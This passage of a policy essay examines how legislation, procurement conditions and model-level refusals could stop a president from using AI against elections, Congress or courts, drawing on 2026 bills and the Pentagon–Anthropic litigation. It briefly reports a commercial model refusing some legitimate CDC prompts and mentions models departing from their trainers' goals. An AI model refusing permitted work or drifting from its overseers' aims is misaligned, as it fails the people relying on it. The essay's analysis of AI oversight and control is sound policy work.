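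A drafter can avoid much of this by basing the prohibition on the criteria the system used. No court can decide whether a policy on drug prices is partisan, but a court may be able to tell from logs whether the system sorted citizens by party before choosing whom to audit. This approach misses partisan schemes that use no political data.

### What the bills of 2026 restrict

The *Fraudulent Artificial Intelligence Regulations (FAIR) Elections Act of 2026* comes closest of any bill to protecting an election from the executive. Senator Jeff Merkley and four other Democrats introduced it in the U.S. Senate on 11 June. Section 4 would bar the federal government from comparing its own data with state or local data to decide who may vote in federal elections. Anyone "aggrieved by a violation" could ask a court to stop it. According to the *Summary* of the bill by Senator Merkley's office (2026),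 at least 25 states have checked their voter rolls since April 2025 against SAVE, a Homeland Security service for verifying immigration status. The checks have covered at least 67 million registrations and flagged tens of thousands of people as possible non-citizens or dead. Some states suspend a flagged registration immediately.

Section 4 would stop a president whose agents compare voter rolls with federal databases to find opponents they can challenge, even though it doesn't mention AI. The plaintiff wouldn't have to prove that anyone wanted to suppress votes. But Section 4 also bars careful checks for dead voters, even if a state asks for them.

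Other parts of the bill depend on the executive's good faith. Section 2 forbids people to spread AI-generated falsehoods about voting. Biometric Update's *US senators propose curbs on AI-generated election deception* explains that the section creates no general criminal offence and leaves enforcement to civil suits by the attorney general, who is unlikely to sue the president who appointed him. Section 3 would let states remove voters only on the basis of government data that the attorney general has approved, which would give the same appointee influence over the rolls.

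The military bills grew out of a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI developer Anthropic. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon responded with coercive measures. In March, Axios reported in *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026) that Senate Democrats wanted to put such limits into law. Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* that month, and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the longer *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* on 2 June.

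| Provision | Who it binds | What it forbids | State of mind | Enforcement and exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAIR Elections Act, section 2 | "A person" | Distributing AI-made falsehoods about voting rules or false depictions of election officials | Knowledge, plus an aim such as stopping someone from voting | Civil suit by the attorney general |
| FAIR Elections Act, section 4 | The federal government | Comparing federal data with state or local data to decide eligibility to vote | No guilty mind needed | Suit by anyone aggrieved |
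| AI Guardrails Act | The Defense Department | Launching nuclear weapons by AI; tracking or profiling people in the US without an individual legal basis; autonomous lethal force without human judgment | Mostly irrelevant | No penalty or right to sue; the secretary of defense can waive the weapons limit |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | The Defense Department | Nuclear targeting or launch by AI; six kinds of analysis of Americans at home; most autonomous weapons | Depends on the purpose of the analysis | No penalty or right to sue; Congress can approve further weapons by name |

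None of these three bills mentions a coup or forbids the executive to attack Congress or the courts. A president who used AI to shut down the Senate would break them only incidentally, for instance if the military tracked senators without a legal basis. Liang's account of the other military proposals, including those by Senators Adam Schiff and Mark Kelly, describes no such ban either. The closest wording is in the summary of a planned ban on superintelligence. The summary, quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, refers to systems capable of "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". But that phrase describes what a machine could do, and the ban would bind companies.

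Lawmakers are trying to pass the military limits mainly through the annual defense bill. NOTUS' *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI* reported that Slotkin expected it to include her text. The Senate Armed Services Committee instead adopted language that largely follows a bill by two other Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. Liang describes this language as less specific on domestic surveillance than the rival proposals, and it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. In mid-November Congress still had to negotiate and pass the final version, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in the midterms and take over on 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Any bill not passed by then lapses, and its sponsor has to reintroduce it.

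### Which systems the clause covers

A drafter can define the covered systems by capability, computing power or function. A capability test is the best match for the danger because it measures whether a system outperforms top experts at strategy, persuasion or hacking. Davidson and colleagues argue that a system's potential uses matter more than its intended purpose, because an army could quickly convert a fleet of general-purpose robots to military use. But if an executive agency runs the tests, the leader's own staff decide whether the law applies.

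Computing power is easier to measure. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. But a fixed threshold becomes outdated as developers find ways to get the same performance from less computation. It also doesn't measure how a model is used, and even a small model can write a hundred thousand voter challenges.

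Gillibrand's bill mostly defines what it covers by how the AI is used. It lists military uses that count as high-consequence, such as support for lethal targeting, and the secretary of defense can add to the list. But a model is a frontier model under the bill only if the secretary designates it. A contractor's duty to report security incidents therefore depends on a decision by the secretary, whose department the bill is supposed to restrain.

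A prohibition is better defined by the system's function than by a threshold, and it can cover any automated system. Deleting a legislature's records is wrong whether the software is advanced or crude, and nobody should escape conviction by showing that the model failed a benchmark. Thresholds make more sense for duties that cost money, such as testing. The clause should also avoid the existing statutory definition of AI, which both military bills borrow. That definition describes a system that works towards "human-defined objectives", and a defence lawyer might argue that this excludes an agent that set its own goals.

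### Whom it binds

Slotkin's and Gillibrand's bills bind only the Defense Department, so a president could move domestic surveillance to the Department of Homeland Security or run it from the White House. Section 4 of the FAIR Elections Act binds "the Federal government", so moving the work to another federal agency would not avoid the prohibition. A drafter should still name the president. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court refused to treat the president as an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act because Congress had not expressly included him. Section 2 of the FAIR Elections Act uses the term "a person", which courts usually presume excludes the government itself.

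The clause should also bind the officials and contractors a president still needs, since they lack his immunity. Developers are a harder case because they can't watch every use of a model on a classified network, and strict liability for a customer's misuse would push them out of government work. It is fairer to make a developer liable only if it keeps helping after it learns of the misuse.

A president is also a party leader and often a candidate, and his campaign may use AI just as his opponents' campaigns do. The clause should therefore apply when someone uses public authority, data, money or systems, and leave private campaigning to election law.

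### Which acts, and with what state of mind

A drafter can forbid a result, such as interference with an election, or forbid particular acts by listing them. A ban on results covers methods nobody has thought of yet, which matters when AI may find new ones. A list gives fair warning, and an official without a law degree can follow it. A drafter can also combine the two, for instance by forbidding anyone to keep legislators from meeting and naming the main ways of doing so.

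In criminal law, a person acts purposely if he wants the result, knowingly if he is practically certain of it, and recklessly if he consciously takes an unjustifiable risk. Requiring proof of purpose protects defendants best, but prosecutors may be unable to prove it against a president who gives a vague order such as "clean up the rolls." If recklessness were enough to convict, officials could go to prison over software they didn't understand, and many would stop using it.

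Requiring proof that the official knew is a reasonable compromise if the clause adds a rule about notice. Under that rule, an official could no longer claim ignorance once someone had told them in writing that a system was striking eligible voters off the rolls. A court should be able to order the official to stop without proof of a guilty mind, though a prison sentence should require it. Section 4 of the FAIR Elections Act shows that a civil rule can omit that requirement.

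### Which uses to exempt

Governments have good reason to let AI probe the computers of a legislature or election office, because defenders have to find a weakness before they can repair it. Davidson and colleagues point out that defensive and offensive cyber work look much alike, and suggest that several people, with help from AI, should monitor, log and review such work. Gillibrand's bill exempts the defence of the department's own networks, responses to a specific and credible threat to its people or property, and analysis with the consent of the person concerned. Consent is the safest of these exemptions for a clause about other branches because it leaves the decision to the target, so a security test would be lawful if the Senate asked for it.

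Slotkin's bill lets the secretary of defense personally waive its limit on autonomous weapons for up to a year at a time. He must certify that extraordinary circumstances require the waiver and that the system is no more likely than trained operators to depart from a commander's intent. Congress learns of the waiver within five days but has no vote on it. He cannot waive the limits on surveillance or nuclear launch. A waiver like the one for autonomous weapons would make a rule against coups worthless, because the president could dismiss a secretary who refused to grant it.

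### A first version, and five cases

The following clause is an illustration, in the broad language that a legislator might try first.

> **Illustration, first version**
>
> (1) The President, and any officer, employee or contractor of the United States, shall not use an automated system to interfere with an election, a legislature or a court, or to serve the interests of a political party.
>
> (2) Anyone who knowingly breaks this rule commits an offence.
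>
> (3) This rule does not apply to activities for national security.

The clause forbids the president's AI agents from breaking into the Senate's servers and deleting a committee's evidence, but the national security exemption would allow it if the White House claimed that it was hunting a foreign spy on the committee's staff. This is a realistic worry, since in 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that CIA employees had improperly accessed computers that Senate staff were using to investigate the agency's interrogation programme, and the Justice Department brought no charges. In another respect the clause is too broad, because "a legislature" includes foreign parliaments, which are ordinary intelligence targets.

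An opponent would also object that the Constitution makes the president commander in chief, so Congress cannot tell him which cyber tools or weapons to use. This objection has some force abroad, but much less at home. The Constitution gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Supreme Court held a navy captain liable for seizing a ship under presidential orders that went further than Congress had allowed. Commanding an army does not require a power to attack Congress, the courts or an election, and a president who defied the clause would be acting where his power is weakest under Jackson's test. A limit on machines can also protect the president's command. *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026), from Senator Slotkin's office, explains that her nuclear rule leaves the launch decision "solely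 with the Commander-in-Chief". Leaving foreign operations out of the clause would be a sensible concession.

Suppose that ten days before an election, the White House sends every voter a message about a new medicine subsidy, and a model tailors each message to the reader's fears. If the messages are true, they arguably don't interfere with the election. They do serve the president's party, but so does a plain leaflet that tells pensioners how to claim the subsidy, and the clause gives no way to distinguish the tailored messages from the leaflet.

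The objection that this clause is too vague to enforce is correct. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes posing a "serious potential risk" of injury, because judges could not tell which crimes those were. "The interests of a political party" is no clearer, and a new attorney general could use it to prosecute officials of the previous administration. But the problem is the wording, which can be made more precise. Gillibrand's bill defines "pattern-of-life analysis" as using data over time to infer people's habits, movements, associations or routines, so an analyst can tell what to avoid. The military proposals also rely on a less precise phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", which Liang says has lacked a clear definition in Pentagon policy.

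The clause could bar the White House from choosing the recipients of official messages by party or hiding where the messages come from. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a House bill, the REAL Act, that would make federal officials disclose AI-generated content in their publications. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court went further in 1977, ruling that the government's publicity before the 1976 election had violated the constitution and that a government must show more restraint as a vote approaches. An American legislature could set a fixed quiet period, which would be easy to enforce but would also delay useful notices.

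In the third case, a federal agency uses AI to draft 40,000 lawsuits and motions in a month, and the courts that hear challenges to the president's orders fall far behind. That may count as interference, but the number of filings cannot be the test, because a lawful drive to collect unpaid student loans may burden courts just as much. Antitrust law has a better test, which treats a lawsuit as a sham if it is objectively baseless and the plaintiff uses the process itself to hurt a competitor. Federal court rules also require a lawyer to sign the government's filings and vouch for their basis, which keeps a person involved. The clause is also too narrow, because it misses suits that the president's allies file with private money, though the right to petition would protect those suits unless they were baseless.

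A ban that depends on proving motive would be hard to enforce against selective prosecution. If a president had an AI system search the tax, customs and benefit records of 5,000 opposition donors for any offence, and it found 300 real ones, prosecutors would deny any party motive and point to the evidence of guilt. Under *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), a court will not order prosecutors to reveal how they chose whom to charge unless the defendant has some evidence that the government spared similar people. A rule about the criteria for choosing whom to search would work better, because this search covered only donors to one side. Slotkin's bill requires an "individualized, articulable legal basis" for tracking or profiling, and a donation is not one. If that wording applied to every agency, it would forbid the search. The constitutional obstacle is *Trump v. United States* (2024), in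 which the Supreme Court treated decisions about whom to investigate and prosecute as belonging exclusively to the executive. The clause may therefore bind the officials who run the search more securely than the president who orders a prosecution.

Finally, suppose a Treasury economist asks a model how a tax credit would affect incomes in each congressional district, and White House aides use the answer to win over wavering members. This is normal government, but the first version might make it a crime because passing the bill would help the president's party. Officials would stop using the tools or consult a lawyer about every query, causing the loss of productivity that Davidson and colleagues fear.

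### The revised version

> **Illustration, revised version**
>
> (1) No one using the executive authority, data, money or systems of the United States, including the President, an official or a contractor, may use an automated system to plan or carry out any of these acts:
>
> (a) entering, altering or disabling the information systems of Congress, a state legislature, a court or an election office without its consent or a judge's warrant;
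>
> (b) keeping legislators, judges, voters or election officials from their lawful functions by force, by threats, or by disrupting travel, power or communications;
>
> (c) using party, vote, donation or political opinion, or a substitute for these, to choose whom to investigate, prosecute, audit, challenge as a voter or address in an official message;
>
> (d) sending voters an official message that conceals its source, or that is false about when, where, how or whether they may vote;
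>
> (e) filing court papers that have no reasonable basis in law or fact and that delay a court or exhaust an opponent.
>
> (2) It is no defence that no other person took part.
>
> (3) A person or institution harmed by a breach may ask a court to stop it, whatever the user intended.
>
> (4) Anyone who knowingly breaches this section, or who has authority to stop a breach and lets it continue after written notice, commits an offence.
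>
> (5) This section does not restrict policy analysis that involves none of these acts, or operations against institutions outside the United States.

| Case | Result under the revised clause | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking a legislature | Paragraph (a) forbids it, and a claim of counter-espionage no longer excuses it | The executive might obtain a warrant with false evidence |
| Personalised messages before a vote | Paragraphs (c) and (d) forbid political targeting and hidden sources; the plain leaflet remains lawful | True messages tailored to age, job or fears remain lawful in any volume |
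| Litigation meant to swamp courts | Paragraph (e) forbids baseless filings; the loan drive remains lawful | Thousands of weak but arguable claims, and suits by private allies, escape |
| Selective prosecution | Paragraph (c) forbids a search limited to one side's donors | A president can still name his targets one at a time without using software |
| Ordinary policy analysis | Lawful under subsection (5) | A search for legal ways to weaken a court may involve none of the listed acts |

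The riskiest word in the revised version is "substitute" in paragraph (c). It prevents an agency from replacing party membership with a list of postcodes or employers that picks out the same people, but it could also land an honest audit programme in court for happening to begin in a heavily Democratic city. The judge would then have to ask whether the agency had a non-political reason for its choice, which brings back part of the argument about motive. That argument would be narrower, covering one programme and one set of search criteria, but a court could consider it only if the agency had kept a record of what the system searched for.

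## Attach conditions to the AI systems that government buys and uses

A prohibition is usually enforced after someone has broken it. Conditions on the AI can work earlier, by keeping a dangerous system away from the executive or by making the system refuse a prohibited order. Congress can set conditions by statute, a supplier can write them into its contract, and a developer can train them into the model. A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic showed how weak a supplier's position is, and one of the resulting rulings also threatens the limits that developers build into their models.

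### Approval before deployment

An authorization requirement means the president needs a law before he can start a deployment, so he can't go ahead while Congress delays. Without the requirement, Congress has to pass a law to stop a deployment, and the president can veto it. Senator Gillibrand's bill on military AI would require Congress to approve most autonomous weapons by name.

Congress has to give its approval by statute. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a procedure that let one chamber of Congress overrule an executive decision, because congressional acts with legal effect must pass both chambers and go to the president to sign or veto. The law therefore can't leave approval to a committee. The initial statute has to ban the listed systems from the start and let a later statute lift the ban, ideally for a fixed period.

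Congress could not vote on each of the thousands of AI uses in the federal inventory, and most do not need a vote. The requirement could be limited to AI that can use force inside the United States, change voter rolls or court records, or issue military orders. It also has to allow for developers replacing their models. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Anthropic cannot update its Claude models like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace the old one. Approval of one version would therefore lapse with each replacement, while approval of "Claude" would cover a far more capable successor. It makes more sense for Congress to approve a function and set a limit on tested capability, above which the agency would need another vote.

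Germany's rules on military deployments offer a model for handling emergencies. Its Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that the government needs the consent of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, to send armed forces on operations abroad. A 2005 statute lets the government act first when danger is imminent, but requires it to seek approval at once and end the operation if the Bundestag refuses. Minor missions go ahead unless a parliamentary group or five percent of members ask for a debate within seven days. A similar design would let an American president deploy a defensive AI system during a cyberattack without a permanent exemption. Congress could not copy the refusal vote, because of *Chadha*, but it could make the emergency permission expire after thirty days unless a new law extended it.

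### Conditions on money

Congress can do much the same through the budget. The Constitution requires an appropriation before money leaves the Treasury, and spending acts often forbid using the funds for a particular activity. Congress could refuse money for AI agents that search voter rolls, or withhold part of an agency's budget until the agency hands over test results. The defense policy act for 2026, for example, withheld a quarter of the travel budget of the defense secretary's office until Congress received material that included unedited video of strikes on suspected drug boats. Officials who knowingly spend money that Congress has refused commit a crime under the Antideficiency Act, though prosecutors have hardly ever brought charges under it.

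The Constitution forbids some conditions. In *United States v. Lovett* (1946), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not cut off the salaries of three named officials to punish them for supposed disloyalty. Congress also can't use its control over funding to take over a power that belongs to the president alone, although the executive and Congress disagree about how many such powers exist.

The Constitution forbids army appropriations that last longer than two years, so every Congress has to decide again whether to keep an army. Attorneys general have read this limit as covering soldiers' pay and upkeep but not weapons. An army that spent less on soldiers and more on autonomous systems would therefore depend less on this regular vote. Congress could restore this check by also limiting appropriations for listed AI systems to two years.

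Spending bans are easy to evade when they leave out part of the executive. In 1984 Congress barred the CIA, the Defense Department and other agencies involved in intelligence from funding the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. National Security Council staff claimed the ban did not cover them, and used private donations and the proceeds of secret arms sales to Iran to keep supplying the rebels. AI makes such bans easier to evade because the system may cost the government almost nothing. Anthropic, for example, has committed substantial resources to securing critical software with its Mythos model, free of charge to national security customers. A spending ban should therefore name the White House and cover donated systems, along with the staff, data and buildings an agency needs to run them.

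Spending conditions are easier to pass than a permanent statute because Congress can put them into a bill that the president badly needs, although a president who dislikes one can threaten to veto the whole budget. They are also easier to lose, because they usually last only as long as the act that contains them, often a single year.

### Several suppliers and divided command

The Pentagon has partly followed Davidson and colleagues' recommendation to use several suppliers. In July 2025 it signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. But having several suppliers gives little protection against a secret loyalty if each weapons programme relies on a single model. A useful rule would require a second developer's AI to inspect what the first developer's AI designed, and require the Pentagon to keep a working alternative for each critical task.

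Competition among suppliers also makes them less able to restrain the government. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised Anthropic's concerns. A leader with four suppliers can drop the three that object and keep the fourth. The legislature therefore has to set the same minimum conditions for all suppliers, or the most obedient company will win the work.

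The procedure for launching nuclear weapons is a misleading model for dividing command of military AI among several people, because the president alone decides whether to launch. Two officers must act together to carry out the order, but they confirm only that it is authentic. A rule that two senior officials must agree would also be weak if the president can dismiss them, as *Trump v. Slaughter* appears to allow, because he could keep replacing a reluctant official until he found a willing one. But dismissals take time and attract attention, as President Nixon found in October 1973.

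Congress cannot hold the second key itself, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress may not give an official it can remove a role in carrying out the law. A judge is a better choice for domestic operations. Since 1978, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has required the executive to get a special court's approval for much of its national security wiretapping on American soil, and Congress could require similar approval for AI systems that use force or search personal data. The software also has to enforce this division of control, because an administrator who can reissue everyone's passwords can command the system alone.

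### What Anthropic refused

American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Anthropic's terms for this work allowed many uses that the company forbids to ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These restrictions were in place when the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

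The restrictions were written promises that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. Claude Gov has a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but the monitor cannot block anything and Anthropic has no access to the scores. If the Pentagon had used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, Anthropic would probably have found out through press reports.

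In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two exclusions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

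On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February.

President Trump responded the next day by ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even unrelated business. In early March he formally designated Anthropic under two statutes, section 3252 of Title 10 and section 4713 of Title 41. Yet on 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memo gave the reasons for the designation, wrote to Amodei in an email about a draft contract, "I think we are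 very close here."

### The rulings

Anthropic sued on 9 March and had to file in two places because the two statutes have different routes of appeal. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin issued an injunction on 26 March that blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation. She did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and it could still switch to another supplier by lawful means.

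The section 4713 designation stayed in force because the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2026) refused on 8 April to suspend it. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but they thought the harm was mainly financial. They gave more weight to the danger of forcing the military to keep an unwanted supplier during an armed conflict. They did not decide whether the designation was lawful, but they ordered an expedited hearing. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at that hearing in May.

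On 27 August Judge Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models of its type, and it relied instead on its loss of trust in the company. Lin found that this loss of trust came from Anthropic's public criticism, which the First Amendment protects. She rejected one of the company's broader claims, that Trump's order breached the separation of powers. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal.

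The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. The courts reached different outcomes partly because the two statutes are worded differently (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*), but they also disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted.

| Issue | San Francisco, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
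| Source of the risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Need for a bad motive | Yes, and Anthropic had none | No, because training a model to refuse tasks counts as manipulating it |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for its criticism | The government acted because of the contract dispute |
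| Due process | Anthropic should have had a hearing first | A later hearing was enough because the matter was urgent |
| Result | The designation and the wider bans were unlawful | The Pentagon may exclude Claude from its systems and its contractors' work for it |

According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic had noble intentions but held that only the company's conduct mattered. National Law Review points out that on this reading the government could designate a software firm a supply chain risk merely because it can cut off a customer who doesn't pay. Judge Karen Henderson similarly warned in her dissent that the government could now designate any contractor for enforcing a lawful restriction that the government dislikes. She would have limited "manipulate" to deceptive or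 subversive acts.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request, warning that no developer can keep its safety commitments "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation" (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit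 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

Anthropic won only narrow protection. Under Judge Lin's ruling, the government may not impose sweeping penalties on a company for criticising it, and must give the company a chance to respond before damaging its reputation in this way. The D.C. Circuit found no retaliation for speech in this case, though it did not deny that such retaliation is unlawful. Neither court held that the government must accept a supplier's limits, and Judge Lin described the Pentagon's freedom to choose its AI supplier as undisputed.

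### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The government's main argument is that voters elect a president to command the armed forces, and nobody elected Anthropic's executives. Trump wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief, and Hegseth accused the company of seeking "veto power" over operations. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) spoke for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but he objected to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then can't be sure what will work.

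This argument has some merit. A commander should not have to phone a company during an attack, and Michael claimed in a sworn declaration that Anthropic's leaders had proposed such calls for exceptions to its two exclusions. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. Michael still called the company a supply chain risk on CNBC on 20 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost on a political website. He complained that its terms forbid "battlefield management" and weapons development, a wider restriction than the two exclusions in the court record.

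The Pentagon's spokesman said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. If that was true, the Pentagon was fighting over who would decide on such uses rather than over anything it planned to do.

By the democratic argument, a company should not have the last word, but that does not mean the executive should. Congress is also elected and can make rules for the armed forces. "All lawful uses" also sets few limits where the law has gaps, and the executive's own lawyers are the first to judge what is lawful. If Congress wrote the two exclusions into law, a supplier would not need to insist on them, and the government could not call them a company's private morality.

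### Current rules on "any lawful use"

Hegseth had already made the Pentagon's demand general policy. His memo of 9 January 2026 ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The General Services Administration, which arranges purchases for civilian agencies, published a similar draft clause in March. It would have required suppliers to license AI for any lawful government purpose and barred their systems from refusing work because of the supplier's own policies.

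OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. The section of the agreement that OpenAI published lets the Pentagon use the AI for all lawful purposes. It rules out using the AI to direct autonomous weapons independently, but only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon can change its own policy, so it could weaken that part of the limit itself. Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, told his staff that the agreement's safety measures were "safety theater".

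These terms don't weaken a statute, because once Congress forbids an act, it is no longer a lawful use, and the contract stops permitting it without having to be renegotiated. Congress could also require each AI contract to include the statutory prohibition, let the supplier suspend service after written notice of a breach, and forbid the government from retaliating. Suppliers would still need a way to learn of a breach. Claude Gov already keeps risk scores that Anthropic can't read, so Congress could have those scores sent to a body outside the department that uses the system.

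### AI that refuses unlawful orders

A limit built into the model works even if the supplier cannot see how the government uses it. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law. They call an agent that would carry out its user's crimes an "AI henchman". They propose that the law place duties directly on AI agents, which does not require giving those agents rights.

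O'Keefe and colleagues point out that current models can read a statute and reason about it in ordinary language. Earlier legal scholars imagined that programmers would have to translate each rule into code, which works for speed limits but not for a term such as "unreasonable search". In high-stakes settings such as government, O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to comply rigorously with a broad set of laws, including the core of constitutional and criminal law, but not with every rule on the books. An agent that stopped work over a trivial breach of a filing regulation would be useless, and people would look for a way to switch the restriction off.

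Many of these laws depend on the offender's state of mind, and nobody knows how to establish an AI's intentions. A designer can avoid this problem by asking whether the act would be illegal if a human official did it with the same information. If an AI is told to delete a Senate committee's files, for example, the act would fairly clearly be illegal for a human official.

Limits built into AI models have failed both by not restraining the model and by blocking legitimate work. Judge Lin noted that models such as Claude can depart from the goals of the people who trained them. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used an ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, presumably because questions about disease can resemble questions about biological weapons. Anthropic and its partners had to arrange a version that suited the agency's work.

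In its September ruling, the D.C. Circuit held that a developer manipulates a product, within the meaning of section 4713, when it trains the product to refuse tasks. That covers training an AI to refuse to help with a coup as well as training it to refuse to select targets. The Pentagon could therefore exclude a developer because its model refuses to break the law. If Congress wants law-following AI in government, it has to amend section 4713 to say that refusing unlawful orders is not a supply chain risk.

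### Whose reading of the law

Deciding what the AI should do is harder when lawyers disagree. If it refuses whenever someone has a plausible legal objection, it will paralyse the government, since someone objects to almost every major policy. If it refuses only what is obviously criminal, as military law expects of soldiers, it may help with illegal acts, because a clever legal memo can make nearly anything look arguably legal. O'Keefe and colleagues leave much of this question for further research.

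The standard could depend on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could reverse it. An AI could process benefit claims under a disputed regulation, because a court can order repayment later. But it should not remove 50,000 voters from the rolls a week before an election, because a court could not easily order a new vote. The AI would leave the legal question to a judge and would not act until the judge had ruled.

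In February 2025 President Trump ordered that the president and the attorney general provide the authoritative interpretation of law for the executive branch, and that no employee may advance a contrary one as the position of the United States. If an AI treated their interpretation as the law, the attorney general could remove any legal limit by writing an opinion. In August 2002 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel secretly advised that an interrogator's methods were not torture unless they caused pain like that of organ failure or death. The department withdrew the opinion in 2004, after it leaked.

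Courts have the better claim because their judgments bind the executive, but they decide only the cases that people bring. Since *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a federal judge who finds a policy unlawful can usually protect only the people who sued. Courts also disagree with each other. In October 2026, an AI trying to determine whether the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech would have found opposite answers from two federal courts.

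A statute could set an order of priority for government AI:

- A court order that binds the agency overrides any contrary opinion from the executive's lawyers.
- Without such an order, the AI follows Supreme Court precedent, then the precedent of the appeals court for the place where it acts.
- Where no court has settled the point, it follows the attorney general's written opinion, provided that Congress has received a copy.
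- For acts against elections, legislatures or courts, an opinion from the executive's lawyers is never enough, and the AI waits for a judge.

The AI system also needs access to relevant court orders, and an agency could keep them out of the system's files. Courts could address this by publishing digitally signed orders in a public register, which the system would have to check before it acted.

An AI system is not an officer of the United States. Legally it is closer to equipment, and Congress has long decided what equipment the government may buy and how it must work. Congress may therefore find it easier to require AI systems that refuse unlawful orders than to protect officials who refuse them, even though defenders of the unitary executive theory would object that such a system defies the president's interpretation of the law.

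### The developers' own rules

Developers already publish model specifications that address some of this. Anthropic's version, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), lists a few acts that the model must never commit, whoever asks. One is helping any person or group try to seize illegitimate and extreme control over society, the military or the economy. In less extreme cases, the model has to judge whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether elections and courts can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. Anthropic compares the model to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and applies the rule to its own requests too.

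The document goes further than law-following AI in that Anthropic wants Claude to value checks and balances even where the law does not require them, because laws may fail to anticipate powerful AI or may change for the worse. That would help against the kind of lawful erosion seen in Hungary. It also means that a private company's model would judge which lawful policies are legitimate, which was Hegseth's complaint.

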